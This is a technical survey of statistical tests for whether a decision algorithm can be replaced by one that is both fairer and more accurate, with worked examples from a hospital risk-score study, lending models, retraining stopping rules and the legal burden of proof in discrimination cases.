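$$|P(\hat Y=1\mid S=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid S=0)|=\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,S)|}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

The adversary that maximises this covariance therefore produces the largest possible gap. If it labels 60% of one group and 45% of the other as belonging to the first group, a model built from the representation can have a gap of at least 15 percentage points. The algorithm trains the representation and the adversary on one part of the data, then uses the other part to calculate a confidence limit for the adversary's gap.

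On three real datasets, each with two or three prediction tasks, the method kept the gap within the limit with the required probability. Each of six competing methods either exceeded the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately. But the guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which a trained one only approximates. If the trained adversary is weak, the estimate of the gap from held-out data will be precise but too low. The improvability test avoids this problem because it evaluates the candidate algorithm's own decisions.

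*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained. An improvability test is less restrictive because it can evaluate a candidate from any outside source.

Some experiments also simulate the whole service. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) compares ways of choosing a policy for a call centre, an emergency department and two synthetic problems. It measures how often the selected policy breaks at least one fairness constraint. One synthetic problem has policies close to the fairness limit, where mistakes are most likely. A researcher can run more simulations of the policies that are hardest to judge, which an auditor with a fixed set of hospital records cannot do.

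### Testing several candidates and requirements

The single-split test evaluates only one candidate on the test sample. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to evaluate several without a Bonferroni correction. The aim was to reduce a language model's computation by skipping parts of it, without losing too much accuracy. Three settings control what the model skips, and the experiments covered 6,480 combinations of them.

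The procedure, Pareto Testing, divides the data into two parts. In the first part, it keeps only the combinations that no other combination beats on every objective, and orders them from the smallest p-value to the largest. Each combination's p-value is the largest of the p-values for its separate requirements, as in an intersection-union test. In the second part, it tests the combinations in this order, each at the full level $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. Among those that passed, it picks the one that needs the least computation.

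The tests need no correction for multiple testing because their order is fixed before they begin. The procedure can accept a combination that breaks a requirement only if it accepts the first such combination in the list, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. At the 10% level that Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used, a Bonferroni correction over all 6,480 combinations would require a p-value below 0.000015.

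They tested the procedure on five text classification tasks, with 50 to 100 random divisions of the data. For one task, they report how often the chosen setting lost more accuracy than allowed. Two methods that did not correct for testing many settings exceeded the permitted rate of 10%. One picked the setting that needed the least computation among those with an acceptable measured loss, and the other did the same among those with a p-value below 10%. Each of the second method's p-values was valid on its own, so its failure came from selecting among them. Pareto Testing and the other corrected methods stayed below 10%. Of these, Pareto Testing found the settings that needed the least computation on all five tasks.

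A further experiment limited both the average loss of accuracy and the loss in the worst-affected category of text. The limit on the average loss determined the result when it was strict, but the limit on the worst-affected category did when the average limit was looser.

Part of the safety margin came from a cautious measure of loss. The method counts cases that the full model gets right and the reduced model gets wrong, but does not subtract cases where the reverse is true. In the earlier worked example, the candidate corrected 70 of 1,000 decisions in group $r$ and made 30 correct ones wrong. This measure would record a loss of 3%, although accuracy rose by four percentage points. It is suitable for finding a reduced model that is nearly as good as the full one, but it cannot show that a candidate is more accurate.

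If the first candidate passes, an organisation testing in a fixed order can test others and then choose among several proven improvements, for instance the one with the smallest gap. If the first fails, testing stops, so a fixed order would make it no easier than testing a single candidate to show that a better algorithm exists.

### Fairness gains on new data

In 2024, Black, Gillis and Hall used the name "D-hacking" for the discrimination version of p-hacking, in which someone chooses a model because it looks fair in a particular sample. The experiments with Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints illustrate the risk. Both methods enforced fairness during training but often returned unfair models when the training set was small. Luo and colleagues also criticize methods that estimate an upper limit on unfairness from training and validation data, because overfitting can make the estimate too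 low.

How much of an apparent gain remains on held-out data depends on whether the models really differ. In experiments by Hays and colleagues, population disparity often differed by about 20% between the retrained models with the highest and lowest disparity, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Choosing the least disparate model therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was a set of random forests trained on American mortgage records, where this choice could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

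If the models' true gaps are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, and each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation $s$, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that carries over to new data is, on average,

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

Suppose that a firm trains 20 models and chooses the one with the smallest measured gap, and that $s$ is two percentage points with 500 people per group. The next table compares models whose true gaps have a standard deviation of four points with models that are all equally unfair. The reductions are relative to the average model.

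| People per group | Apparent reduction, models differ | Real reduction, models differ | Apparent reduction, models identical | Real reduction, models identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.0 points | 4.0 points | 11.8 points | 0 |
| 500 | 8.4 points | 6.7 points | 3.7 points | 0 |
| 5,000 | 7.6 points | 7.4 points | 1.2 points | 0 |

With 50 people per group, the two searches look almost equally successful, although one of them produced no real reduction. With 5,000 per group, the apparent reduction is close to the real one when the models differ and small when they don't.

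Firms with more data may also gain less from retraining. Hays and colleagues used smaller datasets, and possibly less informative variables, than a typical company would have. They expect models trained on larger samples to vary less, so each additional retraining might bring a smaller improvement.

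## Applications to hospital and lending data

The improvability test has mainly been applied to real decisions through the hospital algorithm from 2019. A large academic hospital used a commercial product to give each patient a risk score, and it automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile in a care programme for people with complex needs. The product predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

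This suggests replacing the algorithm with one trained on the same records to predict illness instead of cost. Auerbach and colleagues tested whether such a replacement would be an improvement by their definition.

### Data and design

The dataset covers 48,784 patients, of whom 43,202 described themselves as White and 5,582 as Black. It records 149 characteristics for each patient: 8 demographic variables, 34 indicators of particular illnesses, 13 categories of cost, and 94 variables for medication and biomarkers such as blood tests. The outcome is the number of active chronic illnesses in the following year. Neither the hospital's algorithm nor the candidate algorithms use race as an input.

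The patient data that Auerbach and colleagues analyze are almost certainly synthetic. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish confidential medical records, so they released artificial ones generated by a statistical model fitted to the real records. The patient counts that Auerbach and colleagues report match that release, although they do not describe the data as synthetic. Their p-values therefore reflect uncertainty about the model that generated the data, but not about how well that model represents the hospital's population. If the model reproduced every relationship in the original records perfectly, including this second uncertainty would raise the variance of a test statistic by about half, and a p-value of 0.0001 would become roughly 0.001. An imperfect model could bias the results in either direction. The two halves of the split data are also less independent than usual, because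 both derive from the same original patients.

The test used the median p-value rule with seven splits. In each one, Auerbach and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They put half of the patients in the training sample and half in the test sample.
2. On the training sample, they fitted a model that predicts the number of chronic illnesses.
3. They found the 97th percentile of the model's predictions in the training sample, and did the same for the hospital's scores. These became the two enrolment thresholds.
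4. On the test sample, they applied each threshold to its own scores and compared the patients that the two algorithms would enrol, using 10,000 bootstrap draws.

They repeated this with three kinds of model: a linear regression, a lasso (a linear regression with a penalty that removes weak predictors) and a random forest of 300 decision trees. Each algorithm enrols about 3% of patients, so the hospital's capacity stays roughly the same. The share varies because the thresholds come from the other half of the data. In a test sample with about 732 places, an algorithm typically enrols about 40 patients too many or too few.

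Accuracy for each group is the average number of illnesses among its enrolled patients, and unfairness is the difference between the two averages. Under the hospital's algorithm, enrolled Black patients have more illnesses on average than enrolled White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be enrolled.

That reading needs some care, because the average number of illnesses among enrolled patients can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same threshold. Suppose a hospital enrols everyone with at least five illnesses. If half of one group's enrolled patients have five illnesses and half have six, while half of the other group's have five and half have nine, the averages are 5.5 and 7. The measure also doesn't account for how many people from each group get a place. The original study provides the missing evidence, since it compared Black and White patients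 with the same score.

### What the test found

In the first split, the random forest raised the average number of illnesses among enrolled Black patients from 6.33 to 7.44, and among enrolled White patients from 5.14 to 7.35. The gap fell from 1.19 illnesses to 0.09 because the White average rose about twice as much as the Black average. The White average rose more because the hospital's algorithm had been giving places to relatively healthy White patients with high costs.

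The first split was one of the two most favourable for fairness. Across all seven splits, the random forest cut the gap by 72% to 93%. The next table shows the results averaged over all seven.

| Algorithm | Illnesses, enrolled Black patients | Illnesses, enrolled White patients | Gap | Median p-value | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's algorithm | 6.54 | 5.13 | 1.41 | – | – |
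| Random forest | 7.60 | 7.35 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| Lasso | 7.49 | 7.27 | 0.26 | 0.0005 | 0.0040 |
| Linear regression | 7.53 | 7.25 | 0.29 | 0.0003 | 0.0049 |

The lasso's average gap is larger than the difference between its two averages because the disparity reversed in two splits, where enrolled White patients were slightly sicker than enrolled Black patients.

All three medians are far below the cut-off of 0.025. The result does not depend on the choice of split, since each of the 21 individual p-values is below 0.005. It does not depend on the choice of model either, since a Bonferroni correction for trying three models would lower the cut-off to 0.0083, and all 21 p-values are below that. A median of 0.0001 is a rough figure because it corresponds to a single bootstrap draw out of 10,000, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value.

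Auerbach and colleagues summarise the finding as dominance within the class of linear classifiers, which enrol a patient when a weighted sum of characteristics is high enough. The linear regression and the lasso support that claim. The random forest is not linear, so its result supports only the broader claim that some algorithm of this capacity does better.

The three models were trained only to predict illness as accurately as possible, and the gap shrank because illness replaced the wrong target. Nobody selected the models for their small measured gap, which makes the result more convincing than a success after a long search would be. The result is a limited guide to harder cases, however, because an algorithm trained on the wrong outcome leaves unusually large room for improvement. A lender that already predicts default may have no such mistake to correct.

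### How many patients the result depends on

The accuracy result for Black patients depends on a small part of the 48,784-patient dataset. Each test sample has 24,392 patients and about 732 places. If Black patients held places in proportion to their 11.4% share of the dataset, they would fill about 84. Obermeyer and colleagues put Black patients' share of automatic enrolments at 17.7%, which would make about 130. The seven splits reuse the same patients, so together they cover only some 170 to 260 Black patients whom the hospital's algorithm would enrol.

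The evidence is weakest for Black patients. In four of the seven random-forest splits, the accuracy test for this group produced the largest of the three p-values and so determined the result. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.27 illnesses for the change in the average for Black patients, compared with an average gain of 1.06.

A gain of that size doesn't depend on one or two unusual people. Replacing a patient who had 15 illnesses with someone who had none would change the average across 130 enrolled patients by only 0.12. But a similar hospital a quarter of this size, with the same true gain, would have a standard error of about 0.54. The gain would then be about two standard errors, and the median p-value would often be above the cut-off.

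### Larger margins

To find how large an improvement the data would support, Auerbach and colleagues repeated the random-forest test over a grid of margins, using the same accuracy margin for both groups. With the accuracy margin at zero, the test rejected the null hypothesis for every fairness margin up to 64%. With the fairness margin at zero, it rejected for accuracy margins up to 9%. They concluded that large gains in fairness are possible without a loss of accuracy, but that the data do not establish that large gains in accuracy are possible without a loss of fairness.

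The results for Black patients set the 9% limit. Their average rose by 16%, with a standard error of about four percentage points, and a test at the 2.5% level can confirm only increases up to about two standard errors below the estimate. The average for White patients rose by 43%. Using a separate margin for each group would almost certainly have confirmed a much larger increase for White patients, so the grid understates the gain in accuracy for most of the people enrolled.

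The 64% figure has the opposite problem, because a large fairness margin makes the kink at zero unfairness matter again. The hospital's gap averages 1.41 illnesses, so a 64% cut leaves an allowed gap of 0.51. The published p-values suggest that each measured gap has a standard error of about 0.37, so the allowed gap is only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

To see why this matters, treat the allowed gap $c$ as known, and let $g$ be the candidate's measured gap and $g^*$ a resampled one. The p-value for fairness is the share of bootstrap draws in which

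$$g-g^*\ \ge\ c-g,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad g^*\le 2g-c$$

A gap cannot be negative, so if $g$ is less than half of $c$, no draw qualifies and the p-value is zero. If the candidate's true gap were exactly at the allowed limit, 1.4 standard errors from zero, the measured gap would fall below half the limit about 22% of the time. Each split would therefore wrongly reject the fairness hypothesis at least that often, instead of the intended 2.5% of the time. Sampling error in the hospital's own gap lowers the rate somewhat but leaves it well above 2.5%.

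The published limit matches this calculation. Doubling the random forest's average gap of 0.25 gives 0.5, and a cut from 1.41 to 0.5 is 64% or 65%. So the limit largely reflects how the bootstrap behaves near zero. An analyst could avoid the problem by testing separately whether the candidate's gap is too large in each direction, as in a bioequivalence trial. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that this would support a cut of around 40%.

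The main finding still holds, because at a zero margin the allowed gap is 1.41, almost four standard errors from zero. The best estimate of the reduction is still about 82%, but the data now establish a reduction of a different size with the stated confidence.

### Illnesses in the same year

The outcome is measured a year after enrolment, so the programme itself could affect it. If the programme works, the patients the hospital enrolled will be healthier by then, and the hospital's algorithm will seem to have chosen patients with less need than they really had. This would make any replacement algorithm look better by comparison than it is.

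Auerbach and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using illnesses in the year of enrolment. In the first split, the random forest raised the Black average from 7.43 to 9.38 and the White average from 5.80 to 8.91, narrowing the gap from 1.62 to 0.47. Every p-value, across all splits and all three models, was 0.0004 or lower.

The programme's effect could hardly have explained the original result, because within a year the programme would have had to prevent more than one chronic illness per enrolled Black patient and about two per enrolled White patient.

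### When accuracy means cost

A hospital could object that it runs the programme to control spending, so accuracy should be measured by the cost of the patients enrolled. Auerbach and colleagues also tested this version, defining accuracy as the average medical cost of the enrolled patients in each group. They still measured unfairness by the gap in illnesses, and the candidate algorithms were the same random forests as before, trained to predict illness.

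This time the test did not reject the null hypothesis that no improvement exists, even at zero margins. The caption of the accompanying figure states this null correctly, but the paper's text twice reverses it, describing the result as a failure to reject the hypothesis that the hospital's algorithm *is* dominated. That wording reads as if the data were compatible with a better algorithm having been found, when the test found no convincing evidence of one.

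Auerbach and colleagues attribute this result to the two algorithms' different purposes. The hospital's product was designed to find expensive patients, so it does well when cost is the measure. The candidates are designed to find sick patients, who are not always expensive. It would be surprising if they were also better than a cost model at finding expensive patients in both groups at once.

Nobody searched for a better algorithm under this definition, so the result provides little evidence about whether one exists. An analyst could, for instance, predict cost and illness separately, rank patients by a weighted sum of the two, and choose the weight using the training sample. With enough weight on cost, this rule might match the hospital's product on spending while enrolling more of the sickest patients.

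Auerbach and colleagues also describe a search that aims directly at the criteria of the test, though they did not use it for these results. It is a mixed integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and all the constraints are linear. For the original measure, based on illness, it works as follows:

1. Each patient $i$ in the training sample has a variable $D_i$, equal to 1 for enrolment and 0 otherwise. The variables must add up to 3% of the sample.
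2. A vector of weights $\beta$ defines a linear rule, and further constraints force $D_i$ to equal 1 exactly when the patient's weighted sum $X_i^\top\beta$ is zero or more.
3. The average illness of the enrolled must exceed the hospital algorithm's average in each group by a small amount.
4. Among all rules that satisfy these constraints, the program finds the one with the smallest gap.

The averages are not linear, because each is divided by the number enrolled from a group, which depends on the rule. To make the problem linear, we can add variables for one over the number enrolled in each group and for the products of these with each $D_i$. A few linear inequalities then force the products to take the right values. In the cost version, cost would replace illness in the accuracy constraints but not in the gap.

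A direct search using half of the hospital data would require a program with 24,392 yes-or-no variables, but current solvers can handle only problems of moderate size. An analyst might have to run the program on a subsample, which would lose some of the precision that makes a direct search attractive.

The cost version also shows that the result depends on the programme's purpose, which no test can decide. With the same patients and candidate algorithms, the evidence for an improvement is overwhelming if the programme is meant to treat illness and absent if it is meant to find expensive patients. Auerbach and colleagues reported both results, but an analyst could have supported either side by reporting only one.

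### The frontier method on hospital algorithms

Liu and Molinari applied their frontier method to hospital care-management algorithms in the 2025 version of their paper. They too found alternatives that were both fairer and more accurate, and these lay on the frontier.

The two studies agree only loosely because they tested different hypotheses. The frontier method counts leaving out a sick patient as an error, while the average illness of enrolled patients does not account for this. The frontier method also cannot impose the hospital's capacity limit, so part of an improvement on the frontier could come from enrolling more patients than the hospital has places for. An alternative on the frontier is the best available for some set of priorities, while the random forests only had to be better than the hospital's product.

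### Lending

The lending studies have concentrated on finding alternative algorithms. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a report for the research organisation FinRegLab, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess split their data to look for lending models that were fairer or easier to interpret. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun used mixed integer optimisation to find the least discriminatory linear model, with applications in consumer finance. Auerbach and colleagues class both as work on identifying a better algorithm. They describe their own addition as asking whether a joint gain in fairness and accuracy is statistically significant.

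Comparing estimates on held-out data removes the winner's curse but does not account for chance error in the test sample. In the earlier worked example, a table of held-out estimates would have shown a fairer and more accurate model, but not that the two-point fall in unfairness could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The omission matters less in a larger sample. With 50,000 borrowers per group, the standard error of the same two-point fall would be 0.2 points, and a formal test would add almost nothing. Large lenders often have that much data overall, but they may not have it for a small minority group or for a rare outcome such as default.

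The 2026 retraining experiments by Hays and colleagues included American mortgage records, but they also concern the search for a model rather than the replacement of a particular lender's model.

The selective labels problem arises in lending because a lender sees repayment only on the loans it approved. The only mistakes its algorithm can make on those loans are approvals of people who later default. Its wrongful refusals, which are usually the mistakes in dispute in a discrimination case, never appear in the data, however large the sample.

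Suppose a lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group. A replacement algorithm would refuse 60 of those 600, of whom 35 repaid and 25 defaulted, and would approve 60 people the lender refused. On the 600 loans with known outcomes, the replacement makes ten more mistakes than the lender, so its measured accuracy is 1.7 percentage points lower. But if 45 of the 60 newly approved people would have repaid, the replacement makes 30 more correct decisions than the lender among them, and its accuracy over all 1,000 applicants is two points higher. If only 20 would have repaid, its accuracy is three points lower.

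Splitting the sample guards against the bias from choosing and testing an algorithm on the same data. It does not correct for the lender's selection of borrowers, because the repayment outcomes of rejected applicants are missing from both halves. A very small p-value from approved loans alone could therefore reflect an improvement among approved borrowers that does not hold for all applicants.

Amanda Coston, Ashesh Rambachan and Alexandra Chouldechova corrected for missing outcomes in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). They looked for the smallest disparity among models that perform about as well as a benchmark. In a credit-scoring application, they built a model with less disparity than the benchmark. Their correction assumes that outcomes are missing at random, which may not hold if loan officers used information outside the dataset.

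The worst-case method of Liu and colleagues does not rely on that assumption, and they are developing software and empirical applications for it. A lender could also collect the missing evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. This would give unbiased estimates of the errors that ordinary lending data do not show, but it would also lead to some extra defaults.

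## Studies of searches that find no better algorithm

When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by cost, they found no significant improvement on the hospital's algorithm. When a result is not significant, the p-value does not show whether no permitted algorithm is better, the sample is too small to confirm one that is, or the selection rule returned a poor candidate.

A confidence interval for the candidate's gains helps show whether the sample was too small. If the interval is wide and includes useful gains, the test needs more people. If it shows that the candidate is clearly worse than the status quo, testing more people won't help, and either the search was poor or no better algorithm existed.

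A failure to reject is stronger evidence that no better algorithm exists when the search is more likely to find one. Suppose that when a better algorithm exists, the search finds one 60% of the time and the test confirms 80% of those it finds. The procedure then misses an existing improvement 52% of the time. Someone who started out thinking a better algorithm was as likely to exist as not should still put the chance at about 35% after a failure to reject. If the search and the test each succeeded 95% of the time, that chance would fall to about 9%.

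### Improvement convergence

Auerbach and colleagues gave a condition under which a large enough sample removes the ambiguity. A selection rule is improvement-convergent if, whenever the permitted class contains an improvement, the candidate's performance settles down to that of some improving algorithm $\gamma$ as the training sample grows. For both groups,

$$U_A^g(\hat a_n)\to U_A^g(\gamma),\qquad U_F^g(\hat a_n)\to U_F^g(\gamma)$$

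where $\hat a_n$ is the candidate found with $n$ people in the dataset and the arrows mean convergence in probability. The rule doesn't have to find the best algorithm. The candidates don't have to make the same decisions as $\gamma$ either, as long as they perform equally well.

By Theorem 2, the probability of detecting an existing improvement with such a rule approaches one if the assumptions of Theorem 1 hold and the candidate's unfairness stays away from zero. The three test statistics then settle at positive values while their sampling errors shrink towards zero, so all three component tests eventually reject. The theorem covers a single split, but the result extends to the median of seven because each split's probability of rejecting approaches one.

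The theorem gives no sample size at which this happens. In the earlier worked example, with 1,000 people per group, the fairness test would have only a 9% chance of detecting a half-point fall in unfairness. However large the sample, some improvements are too small to detect, so a failure to reject can at best be evidence against improvements above a certain size.

Many ordinary searches also fail to satisfy improvement convergence. More data would have made the random forests in the cost-based test better at predicting illness, but not necessarily at finding expensive patients. The condition matters only for interpreting a failure to reject, since a rejection is valid without it. The main hospital result came from a rule that Auerbach and colleagues describe as naive.

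### Searching with mixed integer programs

Auerbach and colleagues also give a simpler version of their mixed integer linear program, for cases where correct classification is the measure of both accuracy and unfairness. Each person $j$ in the training sample has an outcome $Y_j$ and a decision $D_j$, both 0 or 1. The expression $(1-Y_j)+(2Y_j-1)D_j$ equals 1 if the decision is correct and 0 otherwise, so each group's accuracy $\hat U^g$ is a linear function of the decisions. The program is

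$$\min\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\ge\hat U^r-\hat U^b,\quad t\ge\hat U^b-\hat U^r,\quad \hat U^g\ge\hat U^g(a_0)+\iota\ \text{ for } g=r,b$$

At the solution, $t$ equals the absolute gap between the groups. The constant $\iota$ is a small gain in accuracy that the candidate must achieve in the training sample. A further constraint makes the decisions follow a linear rule with weights $\beta$:

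$$\frac{X_j^\top\beta}{C_j}<D_j\le1+\frac{X_j^\top\beta}{C_j}$$

Here $C_j$ is larger than the largest possible absolute value of the weighted sum $X_j^\top\beta$. If the sum is 2 and $C_j$ is 10, then $D_j$ must be greater than 0.2 and at most 1.2, so it equals 1. If the sum is −2, the limits are −0.2 and 0.8, so $D_j$ equals 0.

The choice of $\iota$ affects power. The program minimises only the gap, so it often returns a candidate whose accuracy beats the status quo by barely $\iota$. In the worked example, the accuracy gain for group $r$ had a standard error of 0.99 percentage points. If $\iota$ is half a point, the accuracy test for that group rejects only 13% of the time, even if the whole gain carries over to new people. If $\iota$ is three points, it rejects 92% of the time, but there may be no rule that meets the constraint.

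The theory behind these programs is incomplete.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An improvement-convergent rule gives power approaching one | Proved, if the candidate's gap stays away from zero |
| Many published search methods are improvement-convergent for particular measures and classes | Stated without proof |
| The mixed integer programs are improvement-convergent for linear rules | Conjectured |
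| The linear program for average illness has the same optimum as the original nonlinear one | Proved, for the training sample |
| The fairness test keeps reasonable power when the candidate has no gap | Supported by simulation |

The conjecture may need an extra condition. If several linear rules remove the gap completely but differ in accuracy, the program scores them equally, and its choice could keep changing as the sample grows. The proof of Theorem 2 also does not cover these rules, because they have no unfairness. The test could still detect the improvement, since each of these rules is better than the status quo.

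### A stopping rule for retraining

Hays and colleagues study how a firm that finds no better algorithm can show that it has searched enough. The firm could always retrain its model with another random variation, so they propose a rule that stops the search when the expected benefit of another model no longer justifies its cost.

The firm first sets a threshold $\gamma$, the cost of training one model divided by the value of reducing disparity by one unit. If a model costs \$2,000 and the firm values a one-point reduction at \$100,000, the threshold is 0.02 points. The expected gain from another model is the probability that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average gain if it does. The rule replaces each factor with an upper limit.

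The limit on the probability works because many unsuccessful attempts are evidence that success is rare. If each new model still had a 5% chance of beating the current best, all of the first 60 models would have had to miss the best 5% of possible models, which happens only 4.6% of the time. A firm that checks the results after every model and stops when it likes needs a stricter limit. With an error rate of $\delta$, the limit after $t$ models is

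$$\bar p_t=1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

for $t$ of two or more. The simplest limit on the gain is the best disparity so far, $u$, since disparity cannot fall below zero. The firm stops when $u\,\bar p_t<\gamma$. The table shows the result for a best disparity of ten percentage points and $\delta=5\%$.

| Models trained | Average chance that the next is the best yet | Upper limit on that chance | Upper limit on the expected gain |
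|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.4% | 0.74 points |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.99% | 0.10 points |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.01 points |

Hays and colleagues prove that, when the rule stops the search, the expected reduction in true disparity from one more model is at most $\gamma$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The firm sees only measured disparity, so the proof needs an assumption about the winner's curse, namely that a later winner's measured disparity understates its true disparity, on average, by at least as much as the current winner's does. The inequality printed in the May 2026 version is reversed, but the paper's verbal description matches the direction given here, and the theorem requires it.

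A firm that knows more about its models can use a tighter limit on the gain. If better models are always rarer than worse ones below some level of disparity, the limit halves below that level. Hays and colleagues also tried estimating the limit from the models already trained, but allowing for estimation error made it slightly looser.

They tested the rule on three public datasets. One contains mortgage applications from New York in 2017 and is the only one that records actual lending decisions. The other two contain census records, with income or employment as the outcome. For each combination of dataset and method (logistic regression, random forests or boosted trees), they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. They treated the full dataset as the population, so they knew every model's true disparity.

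In every combination, the gain from one more model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several it was extremely small after fewer than ten. These are the true gains, which a real firm cannot observe. Following the rule generally meant training tens more models than necessary, and the rule did worse with logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

The delay is longer when the threshold is strict. With a best disparity of ten points, the limit is still 1.1 points after 60 models, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 2,100 models. Those models would cost less than ten cents in total at the researchers' estimate of \$0.00004 each. A lender that has millions of records and also has to validate each model would pay far more.

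The guarantee covers only the expected reduction in disparity from one more model. If that is at most 0.05 points, the expected reduction from another hundred models could still be as much as five points, though diminishing returns make that unlikely.

The guarantee also covers only one training procedure, fixed in advance, whose models are independent draws given the data. A firm can add variety to the procedure, for instance by making it choose at random between random forests and neural networks, but the bound does not cover variables, data or prediction targets that the procedure never uses. If the hospital's supplier had retrained its cost model thousands of times, the rule might have shown that further retraining was pointless, even though changing the target to illness would have removed most of the gap.

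### Extrapolating from small models

Someone challenging an algorithm may be unable to search for a better one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) considers a large model that screens written applications and video interviews. A rejected applicant cannot afford to train a comparable model, and the developer can refuse to share its model and data on the grounds that they are trade secrets. Cen and colleagues propose training small models and extrapolating from them to what a large one could achieve.

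They measure unfairness by the gap in selection rates and performance by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. For each gap, the frontier gives the lowest loss that any model of a certain size can achieve. Their main theorem gives a formula for an upper limit on this loss. In the formula, model size and the amount of training data move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Following research on large language models, they assume that the height depends on

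$$C_1+\frac{C_2}{N^{C_3}}+\frac{C_2}{D^{C_4}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training examples. Three more constants set the shape of the curve. The challenger proceeds as follows:

1. Train small models with different penalties for the gap, and measure each one's loss and gap on test data.
2. Trace the lower edge of the resulting points.
3. Repeat this for other model sizes or amounts of data if the budget allows, and fit the seven constants.
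4. Insert the size of the disputed model and of its training set, and compare the predicted frontier with that model's own loss and gap.

The defendant would have to disclose those two sizes, some test data and a small sample of the training data. Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough. But a formula with seven constants can usually fit seven points very closely, whether or not it is right, so there would be no data left to test it. In their own experiment, they trained 300 models of each size, using synthetic data on 10,000 people. The formula matched the results well, but it did so with several different sets of constants.

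That ambiguity could change the outcome of a case. Suppose that, at the disputed model's gap, small models reach a loss of 0.60 with 10,000 parameters and 0.55 with 40,000. For a model with 4 million parameters, the formula predicts a loss of 0.505 if the exponent $C_3$ is 0.5, and 0.477 if it is 0.3. A disputed model of that size with a loss of 0.49 would look better than the frontier if the exponent were 0.5, but improvable if it were 0.3.

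Cen and colleagues call their method conservative. Small models found in practice cannot beat the true frontier, and the theorem gives an upper limit on loss, so the true frontier should be at least as good as the predicted one. But this argument leaves out extrapolation errors, which can go in either direction. The lower edge of the measured points can also look too good, because it tends to include models that did well on the test data by chance. The method has no measure of uncertainty, which Cen and colleagues list as future work.

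The theorem also assumes that group membership is unrelated to the other recorded characteristics and has a simple additive effect on the outcome. The result still held when the synthetic experiment relaxed the first assumption, but there is no test on real data. Because the loss is an average over everyone, a model with a lower loss and a smaller gap might still be less accurate for one group, in which case it would not count as an improvement by Auerbach and colleagues' definition.

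### The limits of the training data

A better algorithm may exist but be impossible to find with the data available. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies this problem for linear models that predict a numerical outcome and must use the same weights for both groups. It measures accuracy by average squared error and unfairness by the difference between the groups' errors.

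The designer chooses how much weight to give each group's error, and the target is the point on the frontier that minimises the weighted error. A model estimated from a finite sample therefore cannot have a smaller weighted error than the target. The weighted error grows with the square of the estimation mistake, while each group's own error usually changes in direct proportion to it, so the mistake mostly shifts error from one group to the other.

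Suppose a model has a single weight, whose best value is 1 for group $r$ and 3 for group $b$. The spread of the input and the noise in the outcome are the same for both groups. If the groups count equally, the target weight is 2. Each group then has an error of 1, leaving out the noise, so there is no gap. If the estimated weight is 2.1 instead, the error is 1.21 for group $r$ and 0.81 for group $b$. The average error rises by only 0.01, but the gap grows from zero to 0.40.

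A search for a fairer algorithm can fail solely because the training sample is too small. Suppose the status quo is much less accurate for both groups, with a gap of 0.25, and the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.1. The search then returns a candidate with a larger gap than the status quo in 53% of training samples, even though a model with no gap exists. This falls to 21% with four times as much training data and to about 1% with 16 times as much. Enlarging only the test sample would not help, because these candidates really are less fair.

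Fallah and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of observations between the groups. If the designer already knows how the inputs vary within each group, the group with noisier outcomes, more varied inputs or greater weight in the objective should supply more of the sample. A lender with few repayment records may still know how the inputs vary because it has application files. If the designer doesn't know this and the best models for the two groups are very different, the sample should be split more evenly.

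Their final theorem bounds the distance between the estimated and true frontiers for all choices of weights at once. The distance shrinks roughly with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people. The bound contains a constant that depends on unknown features of the population, so an organisation could not use it directly to tell a court how much improvement it might have failed to find in its data.

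### The burden of proof

In an employment case under Title VII, the complaining party must demonstrate the alternative and show that the employer "refuses to adopt" it. A null hypothesis of no improvement puts the statistical burden on the same party. It limits the risk of wrongly finding an alternative to 5% but does not limit the risk of missing one. In the worked example with 1,000 people per group, a challenger who already had an algorithm that was an improvement would fail to prove it 63% of the time.

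The organisation therefore benefits from small samples, poor searches and restricted access to data. Cen and colleagues' extrapolated frontier might not help the challenger enough, because it does not produce a model that an employer could adopt. They accept that courts may find it insufficient, but suggest that it could support a request for more data or access to the model. They also cite a 2024 argument by Black, Koepke and colleagues that firms should have to search for alternatives before deployment. The Justice Department's manual on federally funded programmes, which Auerbach and colleagues quoted in January 2025, described the funded organisation as "in the best position to complete this task".

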